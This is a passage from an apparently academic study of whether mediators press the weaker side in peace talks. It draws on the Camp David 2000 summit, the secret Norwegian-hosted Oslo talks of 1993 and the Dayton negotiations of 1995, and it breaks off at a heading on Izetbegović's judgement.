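| The holy site that Muslims call the Haram al-Sharif and Jews the Temple Mount | No Palestinian sovereignty | Palestinian "custodianship" | Palestinian sovereignty, with Israel holding the Western Wall |

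On all four issues, the stronger side moved towards the weaker one. Malley and Agha give Clinton some of the credit because he repeatedly pressed Barak to accept what Barak had refused. Barak complained to Clinton that on substance the Americans were closer to the Palestinians than to Israel.

The Palestinians measured concessions from a different starting point. They held that they had already given up 78 percent of historic Palestine at Oslo, and saw the West Bank as land that Israel owed them, so they did not regard a cut in Israel's claim from 10 percent to 5 as a concession. They had also accepted that Israel could annex some settlements in return for equal land, and could keep the Jewish areas of East Jerusalem.

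#### Israel's lawyer

Clinton lost his temper with both Barak and Arafat at the 2000 summit. When Barak withdrew some of his positions, Clinton shouted that he could not go to Arafat with a "retrenchment". Late in the summit he told Arafat that failure would end the peace process, and that they could let hell break loose and live with the consequences, but Arafat still made no counterproposal.

One reason the threats failed was what the Americans called the "no-surprise rule", their commitment to show Israel their ideas before anyone else. Barak used it to object to proposals he thought went too far. The Americans would then present something close to Israel's position as the most any Israeli leader could accept, and when Arafat refused, they made a better offer. The Palestinians learned that refusing brought better offers and that American proposals were really Israeli ones.

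Aaron David Miller, another member of the team, blamed himself as well as his colleagues. In *Why America Fails as Peacemaker in Middle East*, Miller (2005) wrote that American officials had often acted as "Israel's attorney", coordinating with the Israelis at the expense of successful talks. Khalidi and other critics have since borrowed the phrase from him. In a passage that CounterPunch (2005) quotes, he wrote that clearing everything with Israel first had deprived American policy of its independence. But Miller did not want a mediator without ties to Israel. According to MideastWeb, he said at a panel that April that it was critical to win Israel's trust because Israel held the land and would "do the giving".

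On that view, American bias was an asset that Clinton only partly used. Svensson's argument about protection supports this. Israel could expect Washington to look after its security, so Clinton could ask Barak for concessions on Jerusalem that no neutral mediator would have obtained. But he did not use that influence to make Israel carry out the withdrawal or hand over the villages, as it had already promised. American officials had decided to save their leverage for the final terms because they thought a good enough deal would make the Palestinians forget the broken promises, but Arafat used those promises to judge whether Israel would keep new ones.

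#### The replies of Ross and Barak

Ross replied in *Camp David*, an exchange of letters (Ross, Grinstein and colleagues, 2001). He conceded that Barak and the Americans had made mistakes in tactics and presentation, but denied that either was responsible for the failure. Ross wrote that Arafat had asked for more preparation but refused to let his negotiators do anything that would make it possible. At the summit, by Ross's account, Arafat repeated old myths and invented new ones, such as that the Jewish Temple had stood in Nablus rather than Jerusalem. Ross added that Arafat did nothing when Albright later telephoned to ask him to stop the violence.

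Ross described the Palestinians as "the weakest player with the fewest cards to play", and thought it sensible for a party with little to give to wait for others to propose. But he faulted Arafat for continuing to wait after serious proposals had been made, and concluded that Arafat was not capable of a final settlement. In the same exchange, Gidi Grinstein blamed a succession struggle in which Palestinians attacked any colleague who tried to move the talks forward.

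Barak gave his version in an interview with the historian Morris (2002), in *Camp David and After*. Agha and Malley (2002), writing under the same title, understood his central claim to be that the Palestinian leadership did not accept a two-state solution at all. If he was right, no mediator could have succeeded, and American pressure did not matter.

Arafat's refusals are consistent with both explanations. A leader who never meant to settle would turn down vague oral proposals, but so would one who feared that his opponent would take his concessions and give nothing in return, as Sadat had feared in 1978. In January 2001 Israeli and Palestinian negotiators met without the Americans at Taba, in Egypt, and made more progress, according to Malley and Agha, which counts somewhat against Barak's explanation. But Clinton was leaving office and Barak was about to lose his, so the talks didn't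 show whether Arafat would sign.

All these witnesses had reputations at stake. The Forward's *Mideast Negotiator ‘Not a Believer’ Now* reports that Clinton's former team split, with Miller and Malley criticising how the administration had run the talks and Ross in the opposing camp. Logos' *The Missing Peace*, a review of Ross's memoir, faults him for ignoring his colleagues' accounts in favour of his own. The most useful testimony is therefore what each witness admits against his own side. Ross granted that the Americans had presented their ideas badly, and Malley and Agha thought the Palestinians' main failing was that they could neither accept the American ideas nor offer their own.

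#### Whom Clinton pressed

Clinton's pressure on Arafat was clearest before and after the summit. Arafat gave up his demand for more time because he feared American anger and relied on promises that Clinton then broke. The evidence from the summit itself points against one-sided pressure, since Clinton pressed both leaders and Israel made the larger changes in position.

Afterwards, Clinton publicly blamed Arafat for refusing proposals that he was free to refuse, but did not punish Barak for breaking his promises about the withdrawal and the villages. Malley and Agha say Clinton did this because he wanted to help Barak, whose concessions had put him in trouble with Israeli voters. On their account, Clinton blamed the weaker side to protect a politician who had taken risks for a deal.

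## Oslo, 1993

Clinton could threaten Arafat with the loss of American friendship, but the Norwegians who hosted the talks behind the 1993 Oslo agreement had almost nothing that Israel needed and little they could take away from the PLO. If they still put pressure on the PLO, the weaker side, then a mediator can do so without power of its own.

Much of the evidence comes from Hilde Henriksen Waage, whom the Norwegian foreign ministry commissioned to study the talks. She found no papers in the ministry's files from the months of secret negotiation, so she relied on interviews and the participants' memoirs.

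### The PLO's position

The PLO was short of money and allies in 1993. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Arafat appeared to side with Saddam Hussein, which isolated the PLO politically and cost it its Gulf funding. It also had no seat at the official peace talks, which opened in Madrid in 1991 and continued in Washington. Israel negotiated there with a delegation of Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Sanders, in *Honest brokers*, writes that this delegation hardly hid that it took direction from the PLO, but Arafat still feared that it would replace him.

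Israel was under much less strain. Waage (2000) lists American pressure, the burden of the occupation and the threat from Islamist groups as Israel's main reasons to want a settlement, and concludes that only the Palestinians were badly "hurting". The PLO therefore had the worse alternative if the talks failed. It needed Norway's help to reach the Israeli government, but it did not depend on Norway for arms or for most of its money.

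### Why Arafat wanted Norway

Arafat himself chose Norway as mediator. He first proposed it as a channel to Israel in 1979, and in 1989 he asked the Norwegian foreign minister to pass on an offer of direct talks. Israel showed little interest. Norway was one of Israel's closest friends in Western Europe, a NATO ally of the United States, and one of the last European countries to open contacts with the PLO. According to Waage's *Norway's Role in the Middle East Peace Talks* (2005), the ties to Israel and Washington were part of Norway's appeal to Arafat. Touval would have expected this, since a friend of Israel might be able to secure its agreement.

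A secret channel also suited Arafat. It brought the PLO back into the negotiations and gave him direct control over what the Palestinians offered. The delegation in Washington kept raising settlements, international law and the illegality of the occupation, which Israel did not want to discuss. Arafat could put these issues off if he got something else in return.

### Hosts and messengers

In 1992 Yossi Beilin, who became Israel's deputy foreign minister that year, told Terje Rød-Larsen, head of the Norwegian research institute Fafo, that he wanted to speed up the Washington talks. Israeli law barred Beilin from dealing with the PLO, so he suggested two academics whom the government could disown. On 20 January 1993 the academics met Abu Ala, a PLO finance expert, and two aides in the small town of Sarpsborg.

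The Norwegians booked the flights, paid the bills, kept the talks secret and stayed out of the room. Rød-Larsen and his wife, the diplomat Mona Juul, encouraged friendships between the delegates. Both sides got the same cars and hotel rooms, and often the same food. Waage thinks this equal treatment made the Palestinians feel equal to the Israelis without changing the balance of power between them.

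By March the delegates had a joint draft, although each side could still retract anything it had said. In early May Abu Ala threatened to end the talks unless Israel sent officials. Israel then sent Uri Savir, the top civil servant in its foreign ministry. The weaker side could therefore also threaten to walk out, at least to get a more senior negotiator across the table. The Israeli foreign minister, Shimon Peres, had his own reason to agree, because he thought the PLO's weakness made this the time for a deal.

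Norway's new foreign minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, joined the round of 8 and 9 May and took part in the discussion, which surprised both sides. His presence made it hard for Israel to keep sending academics.

### Israel rewrites the draft

The official talks Abu Ala had demanded brought the PLO worse terms. Yoel Singer, who had spent twenty years as a lawyer with the Israeli army, wrote a new draft that withdrew much of what the academics had conceded. On 10 July the PLO's negotiators returned from its headquarters in Tunis with 26 demands.

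| Issue | Joint draft, March | Israeli draft, early July | PLO demands, 10 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza | Full Israeli withdrawal, then a temporary Egyptian or international trusteeship | Self-rule without a trusteeship, with Israel keeping the settlements and control of security | An international presence to guarantee the agreement |
| West Bank | A gradual transfer of powers | Limited self-rule in the main towns, starting with Jericho | A commitment to Resolution 242, and extraterritorial roads to Gaza |
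| East Jerusalem | Part of the area under self-rule | Left out | Votes for its Palestinian residents |
| Unresolved disputes | Binding international arbitration | No arbitration | Outside arbitration |

The Norwegians told the Palestinians off for going back on earlier agreements. Waage points out that Israel had also gone back on the March draft, and that the Norwegians had excused its changes as "red lines" that everyone had to respect. This difference in treatment is hard to justify. Even if Israel's leaders had never committed themselves to the March draft, which two academics wrote, Arafat had not accepted Singer's draft either.

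### Holst's messages to Arafat

Holst went to see Arafat in Tunis on 13 July, with Rød-Larsen and Juul. The Israelis had told him which questions to ask and which limits to convey. He warned Arafat that the new demands could wreck the talks. Arafat wanted a corridor between Gaza and the West Bank that Israel would not control. Holst insisted that Israel would never accept this and offered the phrase "safe passage", which in Waage's view promised nothing.

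Holst then wrote to Peres that he had been "friendly but firm". In the letter, which Peres later quoted in a memoir, Holst stressed that "the PLO can never achieve a better deal than now". He also reported his impression that Arafat would accept the weaker wording on the corridor. According to Waage's *Postscript to Oslo* (2008), Rød-Larsen and Juul also took Holst's full minutes of the meeting to Jerusalem and answered the Israeli team's questions. Holst told the stronger side where the weaker one was likely to give way, whereas the mediator that Hörner and colleagues describe protects a weak party by sometimes hiding its weakness.

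But Holst also told Peres, in a letter, where Arafat could not give way. Without Jericho, he wrote, Arafat would face an "impossible sales problem" with his own people. The Israeli prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, had strongly opposed including Jericho, but the final agreement included it. Waage writes that there is no evidence that Norwegians tried to make the Israelis see the Palestinian point of view. The letter she quotes is at least a partial exception, although it also helped Israel find terms Arafat could sign.

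At a second meeting on 20 July, Holst told Arafat that self-rule could later turn into full independence. He warned that delaying to argue over a formula would probably be "a fateful mistake", and urged Arafat to have the text signed at the round starting on 24 July. Norway was in no position to promise independence, and nothing in Israel's draft pointed towards it.

These warnings did not work at first. The Palestinians held out on most points in the next round, which surprised the Israelis because Holst had led them to expect concessions. With the talks close to collapse, Savir newly offered mutual recognition between Israel and the PLO if the PLO accepted Israel's latest text. By refusing the earlier terms, the PLO had obtained a better offer about two weeks after Holst claimed it could never get one.

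Holst told Abu Ala that he was responsible for persuading Arafat. On 18 August Peres, who was visiting Stockholm, had Holst telephone the PLO in Tunis to settle the remaining points. The calls lasted eight hours. The Israelis supplied the positions and Holst found the wording, while Arafat had to discuss legal details in broken English. The negotiators initialled the agreement in Oslo two days later. In an interview with Waage in 2002, Peres described the Norwegians' role as "softening the position of Arafat", whom he called "terribly weak".

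During the talks on mutual recognition, Holst passed the Palestinians a note suggesting that they concede certain points, which made them suspect he was on Israel's side. Waage thinks he was mainly protecting the Norwegian project. Washington wanted a signing ceremony within two weeks, and Holst's party was fighting a general election in which a diplomatic success would help. Arafat had wanted a reference to secure and recognised boundaries, but in early September, during two days of telephone calls from Paris, he accepted Israel's right to "exist in peace and security".

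### Why a weak mediator leaned on the PLO

Waage thinks the Norwegians pressed the PLO because they wanted an agreement and had nothing to offer Israel or threaten it with, not because they sympathized with Israel. She argues that they also had to remain acceptable to Israel, since it was the party that could most easily do without the talks. Dennis Ross told her that "Norway had to embrace the Israeli position" because there would have been no deal otherwise.

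Israel could even press the mediator. After the talks became official in May, it said it would end them unless Norway stopped telling Washington about them. Norway complied and misled the United States, its most important ally.

According to Waage, Norway did have ways to reward and pressure the PLO. It could promise aid from Norway and other donors, recognition by Israel and a foothold in the occupied territories. It could also warn that the chance of peace would disappear. Apart from the aid, all of this depended on Israel. The Norwegians used Israel's leverage by repeating its terms to the PLO as friendly advice, and the argument that Israel could wait put pressure only on the PLO.

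Holst's pressure on the PLO was milder than Zoellick's on the Darfur rebels at Abuja, because Holst did not threaten to punish anyone. But he could not have known that the PLO would never get better terms, and he had the motive Kydd describes for exaggerating.

Waage concludes that a powerless mediator between very unequal parties can achieve no more than the stronger one allows, and that only a superpower, or the international community acting together, could impose a fairer agreement. The Washington talks give reason to doubt that a stronger mediator would have helped. Sanders finds that the Americans pressed the Palestinian delegation to accept whatever self-rule Israel offered, however little responsibility it gave them. The Americans also enforced an Israeli veto on delegates from East Jerusalem, after promising the Palestinians in writing that nobody could veto their choices. The American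 drafts of May and June 1993 adopted almost all of Israel's agenda.

Waage allows for this by requiring that the superpower also be willing to use its strength. In her interview with Syse, she names the Eisenhower administration in 1953 and the George H. W. Bush administration in 1991 as exceptions to the usual American support for Israel.

A strong mediator and a weak one therefore both pressed the Palestinians in the same year, though for different reasons. The mediator's power probably did not cause the pressure. Loyalty is harder to rule out as a cause, because Norway was an old friend of Israel. A country without that history might have resisted Israel's instructions more often, but Israel might then have refused to hold talks there.

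### What the PLO gained and gave up

Israel and the PLO signed the agreement in Washington on 13 September 1993. The PLO, which Israeli officials could not legally meet at the start of that year, won recognition from Israel as the representative of the Palestinian people, self-rule in Gaza and Jericho, and the prospect of large sums in aid.

In return, the PLO recognised Israel's right to exist, renounced terrorism and declared invalid the articles of its charter that contradicted these commitments. It had already dropped its demand that Israel also renounce violence. The agreement did not recognise any Palestinian national rights or mention a future state, and it left Jerusalem, refugees, settlements and borders to later talks. Israel considered even listing these subjects a significant concession.

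Israel yielded on some of the wording. It had wanted the PLO to take responsibility for violence by all Palestinians in the occupied territories and to call for an end to their uprising, the intifada. The official letter included neither. Instead, Arafat told Holst in a separate letter that he would call on those Palestinians to reject violence. Peres also promised Holst in a secret letter that Palestinian institutions in Jerusalem could stay open.

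Waage (2004), in *Peacemaking Is a Risky Business*, argues that the PLO was willing to concede so much because it feared that it and the Palestinian cause would be pushed further aside. But the interests of the organisation and the cause were not quite the same. Sanders notes that the American drafts, which only alienated the delegation in Washington, gave the Palestinians more on some minor points than the PLO got at Oslo. Recognition mattered more to Arafat, who could expect to run the new authority, than to a Palestinian whose main concern was a nearby settlement. Arafat may therefore have been willing to make some of the concessions in exchange for his own return, with or without Norwegian pressure.

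### The participants' replies

Jan Egeland, Norway's deputy foreign minister during the talks, told Waage that Norway had been trying all along to persuade Israel to negotiate, because the Palestinians were already overeager. This is a fair description of the early months. Rød-Larsen flew to Israel that spring to get assurances that the Israelis were serious, and bringing a reluctant stronger party to the table helps the weaker one. But the description does not apply to July and August, the period of the complaint, when Israel was negotiating and the Norwegians were urging the PLO to accept Israel's text. Egeland also argued that an imperfect peace was better than a perfect war, but he later accepted that the peace effort had failed in many respects.

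Rød-Larsen and Juul publicly attacked Waage's conclusions when her report came out in 2004. Rød-Larsen said she had misquoted him and had no solid sources. Waage says she sent him the manuscript so he could check his quotations, and that he never replied.

When she presented her findings in Jerusalem, an Israeli in the audience asked who else but the Israelis should have been deciding. Many Palestinians she had interviewed were angry, and she thinks this was because they found it hard to admit that they had accepted a deal on Israel's terms because they were so weak. Neither reaction proves what the Norwegians did, but the Israelis had no obvious reason to concede that they had been deciding if it was false.

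### The missing files

Waage began her research in the ministry's archive in 2001 and found nothing on the secret talks between January and September 1993. Holst, a compulsive note-taker, had died in January 1994, and his widow could not find the papers either. Waage therefore knew his letters only from extracts, many of them in books by Israeli participants.

The record of Holst's firmness with Arafat comes from his own account to Peres, and a mediator reporting to one side has a reason to exaggerate how hard he has pushed the other. The extracts are better evidence that Holst wanted to please the Israelis than of what he said in Tunis.

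A 2005 book by the journalist Odd Karsten Tveit cited some 200 documents from the period, which showed that records existed. Rød-Larsen refused when the head of the national archives asked him for his papers. He wrote in 2006 that the talks had been a Fafo project, and that the parties had wanted to "avoid the reporting and filing routines which civil servants are bound by". He regarded the papers as his own and said he would give them to an archive abroad. The ministry had insisted that its former staff return their papers, but in January 2007 it declared the matter closed.

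Investigators working on another case later came across boxes of documents in Rød-Larsen and Juul's basement, according to NRK's *Professor får sjå dokument frå Rød-Larsens kjellarbod* (2026). On 5 November 2026, Batalden and Möhring reported in *Rød-Larsen og Juuls private Oslo-arkiv er offentliggjort* that several thousand pages had been released. According to *Arkivene etter Oslo-prosessen*, a guide from Norway's national archives (Nasjonalarkivet), the collection combines ministry documents with Rød-Larsen's private papers, and a small part remains restricted for privacy or copyright reasons.

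In 2008 Waage predicted that the missing papers would show even more starkly that Norway had acted as Israel's "helpful errand boy". Historians can now test this against the released files. UA.News' *Norway releases thousands of pages on Oslo negotiations* describes one early find, a text dated 16 August 1993 that proposes a joint declaration condemning future terrorism, so that the two sides would not have to agree about the past. Its author is unidentified, but if a Norwegian wrote it, Norway was looking for at least one formula that would bind both sides equally.

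## Dayton, 1995

The Norwegians at Oslo could not force either side to agree. In Bosnia two years later, the United States could coerce both sides, and it used different means on each. NATO aircraft bombed the Bosnian Serbs in September 1995. In November, at an air force base in Dayton, Ohio, American diplomats gave their last ultimatum to the Bosnian government, which the United States supported against the Serbs.

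The war had begun in April 1992. The government in Sarajevo, led by President Alija Izetbegović, drew most of its support from Bosnia's Muslims, now usually called Bosniaks. It was fighting the Bosnian Serbs. Radovan Karadžić led the Bosnian Serbs, Ratko Mladić was their general, and Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, was their patron. The Bosnian Croats, backed by President Franjo Tuđman of Croatia, had also fought the Bosniaks until a 1994 agreement in Washington joined the two in a Federation.

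Most of the record is American. In 1996 the State Department began interviewing the main American participants, and Derek Chollet used the interviews for a study he finished in 1997. One of the study's aims, according to the National Security Archive (2005), was to let later diplomats apply the lessons of the "Dayton model". Komšić, a Croat member of Bosnia's collective presidency, gives a Bosnian view in his diary, *The Dayton Agreement*.

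### Who was weaker, and when

For most of the war the Bosnian government was the weaker party. In the State Department's *Richard Holbrooke, Chris Hill Interview* (1996), Holbrooke, the chief American negotiator, called it a "beleaguered movement" that controlled only the city of Sarajevo until September 1995, with other areas under separate leaders. In July 1995 Serb forces massacred 8,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. ADST's *The Dayton Peace Accords* (2014) lists the massacre, the shelling of a Sarajevo marketplace and the capture of UN peacekeepers as the events that made a settlement imperative.

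The military balance shifted against the Serbs within weeks. Croatian forces had recaptured land from local Serbs with the help of an American-backed training and equipment programme, according to the FAMA Collection's *A Turning Point*. NATO began bombing at the end of August, and Croatian and Bosnian government troops advanced through western Bosnia. Mladić was physically shaken when Holbrooke met him on 13 September. The Serbs agreed to lift the siege of Sarajevo, and NATO suspended the bombing.

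Izetbegović was angry that NATO's bombing had stopped. Holbrooke recalled that Izetbegović would have accepted a few more days of shelling in Sarajevo in return for NATO's involvement. The Bosnian government owed much of its new strength to NATO aircraft and an allied army, neither of which it controlled. Haris Silajdžić, the Bosnian prime minister, asked Holbrooke's colleague Christopher Hill why his side could take kilometres at a time in the west but not one bunker around Sarajevo. Hill thought the Serbs had better command and supply lines in the east.

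After September, the Bosnian Serbs had worse prospects than the Bosnian government if the war continued, provided that NATO and Croatia stayed in it. But the Bosnian government depended on Washington more than ever.

### Why Washington wanted the offensive to stop

By mid-September Croatian troops were close to Banja Luka, the largest city the Bosnian Serbs held. The American negotiators feared that an attack on it would mean "total war" and end their peace initiative, according to Transitions Online's *A New Bosnia Enter Banja Luka*. They also expected any settlement to return the city to the Serbs, who were a majority there. On 17 September Croatia's defence minister, Gojko Šušak, eagerly showed Holbrooke's team on a map how near his troops were. He disliked being told to stop but promised to, and the offensive halted only after the Americans repeated the demand.

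The Americans may have been less blunt with the Bosnians. Hill did not remember giving them "red lights", only warning them not to overextend themselves and start losing again. Komšić thinks Tuđman also held his allies back, and writes that the Croatian army used heavy artillery to stop Bosnian government troops when they attacked Manjača.

Zartman and Touval would advise stopping the offensive, since doing so kept the losing side from defeat. It protected the same Bosnian Serbs whom NATO had just bombed. It also deprived the Bosnian government of a chance to enter the talks holding more land, though nobody knows whether its troops and Croatia's could have taken and held Banja Luka.

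### Concessions before the talks

Galbraith (2025), who was the American ambassador to Croatia, writes in *The Road to Dayton* that much of what Dayton achieved had been settled during the eight weeks of shuttle diplomacy before it. On 8 September, in Geneva, the Bosnian foreign minister, Muhamed Sacirbey, accepted Republika Srpska, the Bosnian Serbs' self-declared republic, as one of two "entities" within Bosnia. Komšić calls this the only real political result of the war. He says that on 7 September he and others told Sacirbey not to legalise Republika Srpska under any circumstances and to walk out if anyone pressed him. Komšić is certain that Izetbegović approved the concession anyway.

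NATO was still bombing the Serbs at the time. The Bosnian government therefore made perhaps its largest concession while its enemy was losing ground.

A second set of principles followed in New York on 26 September, covering the institutions that would join the two entities. The Bosnians wanted the text to promise "direct" elections, and Milošević objected. Early that morning Izetbegović agreed by telephone with the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, to go ahead, but Sacirbey then called to say the Bosnians could not. Christopher refused to shake Sacirbey's hand. The Americans told Sacirbey that President Clinton would announce that afternoon either that the meeting had succeeded or that it had failed because of him. Sacirbey telephoned Izetbegović and returned to say that the Bosnians accepted.

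Holbrooke said that the Americans had forced their position on the Bosnians "with tremendous threats". The Americans had also promised to keep trying for direct elections, and at Dayton they got them from Milošević "quite easily". Since he gave way so easily in November, he might have done so in September if the Americans had pressed him instead of the Bosnians. Holbrooke thought they should have demanded more from the Serbs in mid-September, when the Serbs were "on the ropes". But the Bosnians had just gone back on an agreement, which would have angered the Americans whether or not the Bosnians depended on their help.

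### Milošević negotiates for the Bosnian Serbs

The Americans chose to deal with Milošević rather than with the Bosnian Serb leaders in Pale. They held him alone responsible for the Bosnian Serbs and met their leaders only as members of his delegation.

Milošević wanted an end to the international sanctions on Yugoslavia, which by then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro. At Dayton he first insisted that the sanctions end as soon as the parties signed. Anthony Lake, Clinton's national security adviser, told him that they would be suspended when the parties initialled an agreement, but lifted for good only once the parties carried it out. Kerrick and Holbrooke reported in *Dayton SITREP #12* (1995) that Milošević accepted this because suspension was what would make a difference to ordinary Yugoslavs.

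Milošević could trade land that the Bosnian Serbs held for sanctions relief. On 18 November he offered to give up most of Sarajevo, saying that Izetbegović had earned it by not abandoning it. By the early hours of 20 November he had also offered hills from which guns could fire on the city, the district of Grbavica, and more land around Goražde, a government-held town in the east. In his memoir, excerpted as *Richard Holbrooke on the Dayton Peace Accords* (2010), Holbrooke guesses that Milošević was fed up with the Bosnian Serb leaders in Pale and wanted to weaken them. Komšić suspected that Milošević was preparing for a later partition of Bosnia.

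Milošević asked the Americans not to discuss his offer with anyone else in the Serb delegation. A rumour went round the base that the Pale Serbs heard about Sarajevo only an hour before the ceremony. According to the BBC, their senior delegate, Momčilo Krajišnik, called the agreement a big mistake and said his delegation had not accepted it. The mediator put little direct pressure on the weakest side at Dayton because its patron made the concessions for it.

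### Tuđman and Posavina

The Bosnian Croats had a similar experience with Tuđman. The 1994 plan of the Contact Group (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Germany) had placed Posavina, a region along the Sava river in the north, in the Federation. Giving it to the Serbs instead would create unbroken Serb territory from Serbia to Banja Luka, and Milošević said openly at Dayton that he and Tuđman had agreed on this "a long time ago".

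Christopher told Izetbegović that the question was settled. Krešimir Zubak, a Bosnian Croat and the Federation's president, refused to sign away the region. By Komšić's account, Tuđman banged his fists on the table and told Zubak that there would be a signature with or without him. Zubak resigned. Holbrooke reported to Christopher that Tuđman had "sold him out", and that Tuđman's side had suggested ignoring Zubak and letting another Bosnian Croat, Jadranko Prlić, sign instead. Prlić signed at Dayton. A German diplomat also asked Komšić to give up his seat in the presidency to Prlić, apologising for the "dirty job", but Komšić refused.

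Komšić says his delegation had to choose between giving up Posavina and fighting on without NATO troops, the Americans or Tuđman. When the Bosnians appealed to the other members of the Contact Group, a French diplomat replied that the Americans claimed to have settled the matter with Bosnian consent.

Touval's *Mediation in the Yugoslav Wars* concludes that collective mediation faces much greater obstacles than mediation by single states. The Americans avoided some of those obstacles by keeping sole control of the map, but this left the Bosnians with nobody else who could change it.

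### From 55 percent back to 51

The Contact Group plan gave 51 percent of Bosnia to the Federation and 49 percent to the Serbs, and all three presidents had accepted that division. Holbrooke's team calculated that the Federation held about 50 percent when the Dayton talks opened, and that Milošević's concessions had raised this to 55. The Americans decided to try to keep the extra land for the Federation. They knew they would have to return to 51 percent if Milošević objected, and they did not answer when he asked about the percentage.

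The Americans had made a poster to show Izetbegović how much territory he had gained. Milošević saw it sticking out from behind a couch in Izetbegović's rooms. "You tricked me," he told Holbrooke, and he refused to give the Federation more than 51 percent of Bosnia. The American mediators had kept the gains from Milošević to help the Bosnians, whereas at Oslo Holst had told the stronger side where the weaker one might yield.

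According to Komšić, the Bosnians themselves had asked for about 55 percent of the territory, as compensation for Posavina and other losses. They expected Milošević to refuse and hoped he would get the blame if the talks failed.

At four in the morning on 20 November, Silajdžić and Milošević shook hands on a map that returned the Federation's share to 51 percent. The land Silajdžić gave up was in a thinly populated part of western Bosnia, but Croatian troops had conquered it. Šušak shouted at him that he had given away territory won "with Croatian blood". Izetbegović then said that he could not accept the agreement either, and it collapsed after 37 minutes.

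That afternoon Clinton telephoned Tuđman and asked him to give some of the land back. Tuđman offered three quarters of what was needed, provided the Bosniaks also gave up some land and he got back part of Posavina. By nine in the evening the Federation's share was down to 52 percent. The Americans asked Izetbegović to give up the last 1 percent. Holbrooke stressed that this was "theoretical land", which Milošević had conceded in the previous few days and the Bosnians had never controlled. Izetbegović refused and renewed his claim to Brčko.

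### Brčko and the ultimatum

Brčko is a port on the Sava, in the narrow corridor that joins the eastern and western halves of Republika Srpska. The Serbs wanted the whole town and a wider corridor, while the Bosnians wanted the Federation to reach the river there. A week earlier, in *Dayton SITREP #9* (1995), Kerrick and Holbrooke had named Brčko as the territorial issue most likely to make the talks fail.

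At 10:30 that night Christopher gave Izetbegović one hour to accept, and Holbrooke added that otherwise the talks would be closed down, not suspended. He had told his colleagues that this should not be a bluff. Silajdžić burst into Holbrooke's room and shouted that Bosnians could never give in to an American ultimatum. An hour later Sacirbey said the Bosnians would give up the 1 percent, but only in return for Brčko. The Americans prepared to announce that the talks had failed.

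The next morning Milošević was waiting in the snow outside Holbrooke's quarters. He offered to let an arbitrator decide on Brčko in a year. Tuđman told Christopher to "make Izetbegovic agree". Christopher and Holbrooke took the offer to Izetbegović and told him they would announce the failure of the talks at ten o'clock unless he accepted, and he did.

Holbrooke credits Milošević with the compromise, Komšić credits the Croatian foreign minister, Mate Granić, and Farrand (2025), in *Compromise and Creative Diplomacy at Dayton*, thinks it came from Christopher. Whoever thought of it, Izetbegović got it by refusing the first ultimatum. He gave up the 1 percent but gained a chance of winning Brčko that he had not had the night before.

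### Threats, promises and concessions

Before Lake met Izetbegović on 16 November, Don Kerrick, an American official at the talks, drafted *Talking Points for Meeting with President Izetbegovic* (1995). Kerrick wrote that if the Bosnian government would not complete an agreement, there would be no American troops, no NATO force and no economic aid. Congress would also not approve a programme to train and equip its army, and the UN peacekeepers would leave. He marked these threats for use "if needed", so Lake may not have made them. According to Holbrooke's memo the next day, Lake told both Izetbegović and Milošević that if they failed, the United States would not try again and European diplomats would take over.

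On 13 November, Holbrooke had already warned Silajdžić of "serious consequences" if Sarajevo caused the talks to break down. Silajdžić answered angrily that threatening Bosnians would only stiffen their spines.

| | Bosnian government | Milošević, for the Bosnian Serbs | Tuđman, for Croatia and the Bosnian Croats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | Public blame and an end to the talks; loss of NATO troops, aid and military training held in reserve | NATO bombing until mid-September; an end to the talks, with sanctions still in place | None recorded at Dayton; a personal request from Clinton |
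| Promises | NATO troops, reconstruction aid, training and equipment | Suspension of sanctions on initialling and their removal later | A separate agreement on eastern Slavonia, a Serb-held part of Croatia |
| Main concessions | Recognition of Republika Srpska, Posavina, land above 51 percent, arbitration over Brčko | Sarajevo, the link to Goražde, direct elections, arbitration over Brčko | Land in western Bosnia that Croatian troops had taken, and Posavina |

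### Whether dependence explains the pressure

Komšić writes of the last days that "all the American and European pressure focused on us". Almost all the threats against his delegation were to withdraw American help, so they could work only on a party that needed it. Tuđman was also blocking an agreement on 20 November, but he received a courteous call from President Clinton. Holbrooke had written the week before that Tuđman "usually holds the aces in this game".

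But the Americans had another reason to press Izetbegović at the end. Once Milošević insisted that the Federation get only 51 percent of the territory, it had to give up land, and Tuđman had agreed to provide most of it. Izetbegović was the last to hold out, and a mediator who wanted an agreement would have pressed whoever was last. His dependence better explains why the Americans could threaten him so strongly than why they pressed him that night. The New York meeting is stronger evidence for the accusation, because the Americans could have pressed Milošević over direct elections there but chose to press the Bosnians.

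Holbrooke defended the pressure by pointing to the terms. He told Silajdžić the Bosnians had at least 95 percent of what they wanted, and wrote to Christopher that the Bosnians knew this was the best deal they would ever get. He also thought a firm deadline was the only chance of success, and that Izetbegović, who had spent nine years in jail for his ideals, cared more about Bosnia as an idea than about the suffering of its people. None of this shows that the Americans pressed the two sides equally, but Komšić confirms some of it. He says the Americans supported his side on most questions other than Posavina, and that the mediators pressed Milošević hard to keep Sarajevo undivided. But his account of trying to shift the blame to Milošević makes the Bosnians look less irrational than Holbrooke and Christopher thought.

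Washington had bombed the Serbs, so loyalty to them cannot explain the pressure. According to Kerrick's talking points for Izetbegović, the Americans were "more than mediators" and wanted the best deal possible for him. In the end, the Americans got their friend to agree, as Touval expects a biased mediator to do, while Milošević and Tuđman did the same with their own clients in Bosnia.

Touval (1996) also wrote about coercive mediation in Bosnia. In *The Mediator's Trap*, Ter Heyne (2021) cites him among others for the view that Holbrooke's coercive tactics changed Serbia's attitude to the war. This coercion helps explain why Milošević came to Dayton ready to give up land, although sanctions had also given him a reason to settle. It does not explain the pressure on the Bosnians. *Muscular Mediation and Ripeness Theory* describes an ideal mediator with enough power to compel both sides, which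 comes closer to what happened, since the Americans could use force and sanctions against the Serbs and could withdraw their help from the Bosnians.

Whether the Bosnian government was the weaker side depends on what would have happened if the talks had failed. The Bosnians seemed "clearly prepared to return to war", according to the report of 14 November, so they did not think their position hopeless. They had better prospects than the Bosnian Serbs as long as NATO and Croatia supported them, but without support from either they might have returned to the position they were in that July. The American threat could therefore have made the Bosnian government the weaker side again, and Izetbegović had to decide with that in mind.

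More pressure earlier might have served the Bosnians better. Touval finds that the agreements ending the Yugoslav wars came too late, after some 200,000 people had died. The National Interest's *The Man Who Saved the Day Sort Of*, a review of Holbrooke's memoir, calls his pushiness far better than Washington's earlier passivity, which had let ethnic cleansing continue. However, most of that pressure would have had to fall on the Serbs, who were then winning.

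### Izetbegović's own judgement

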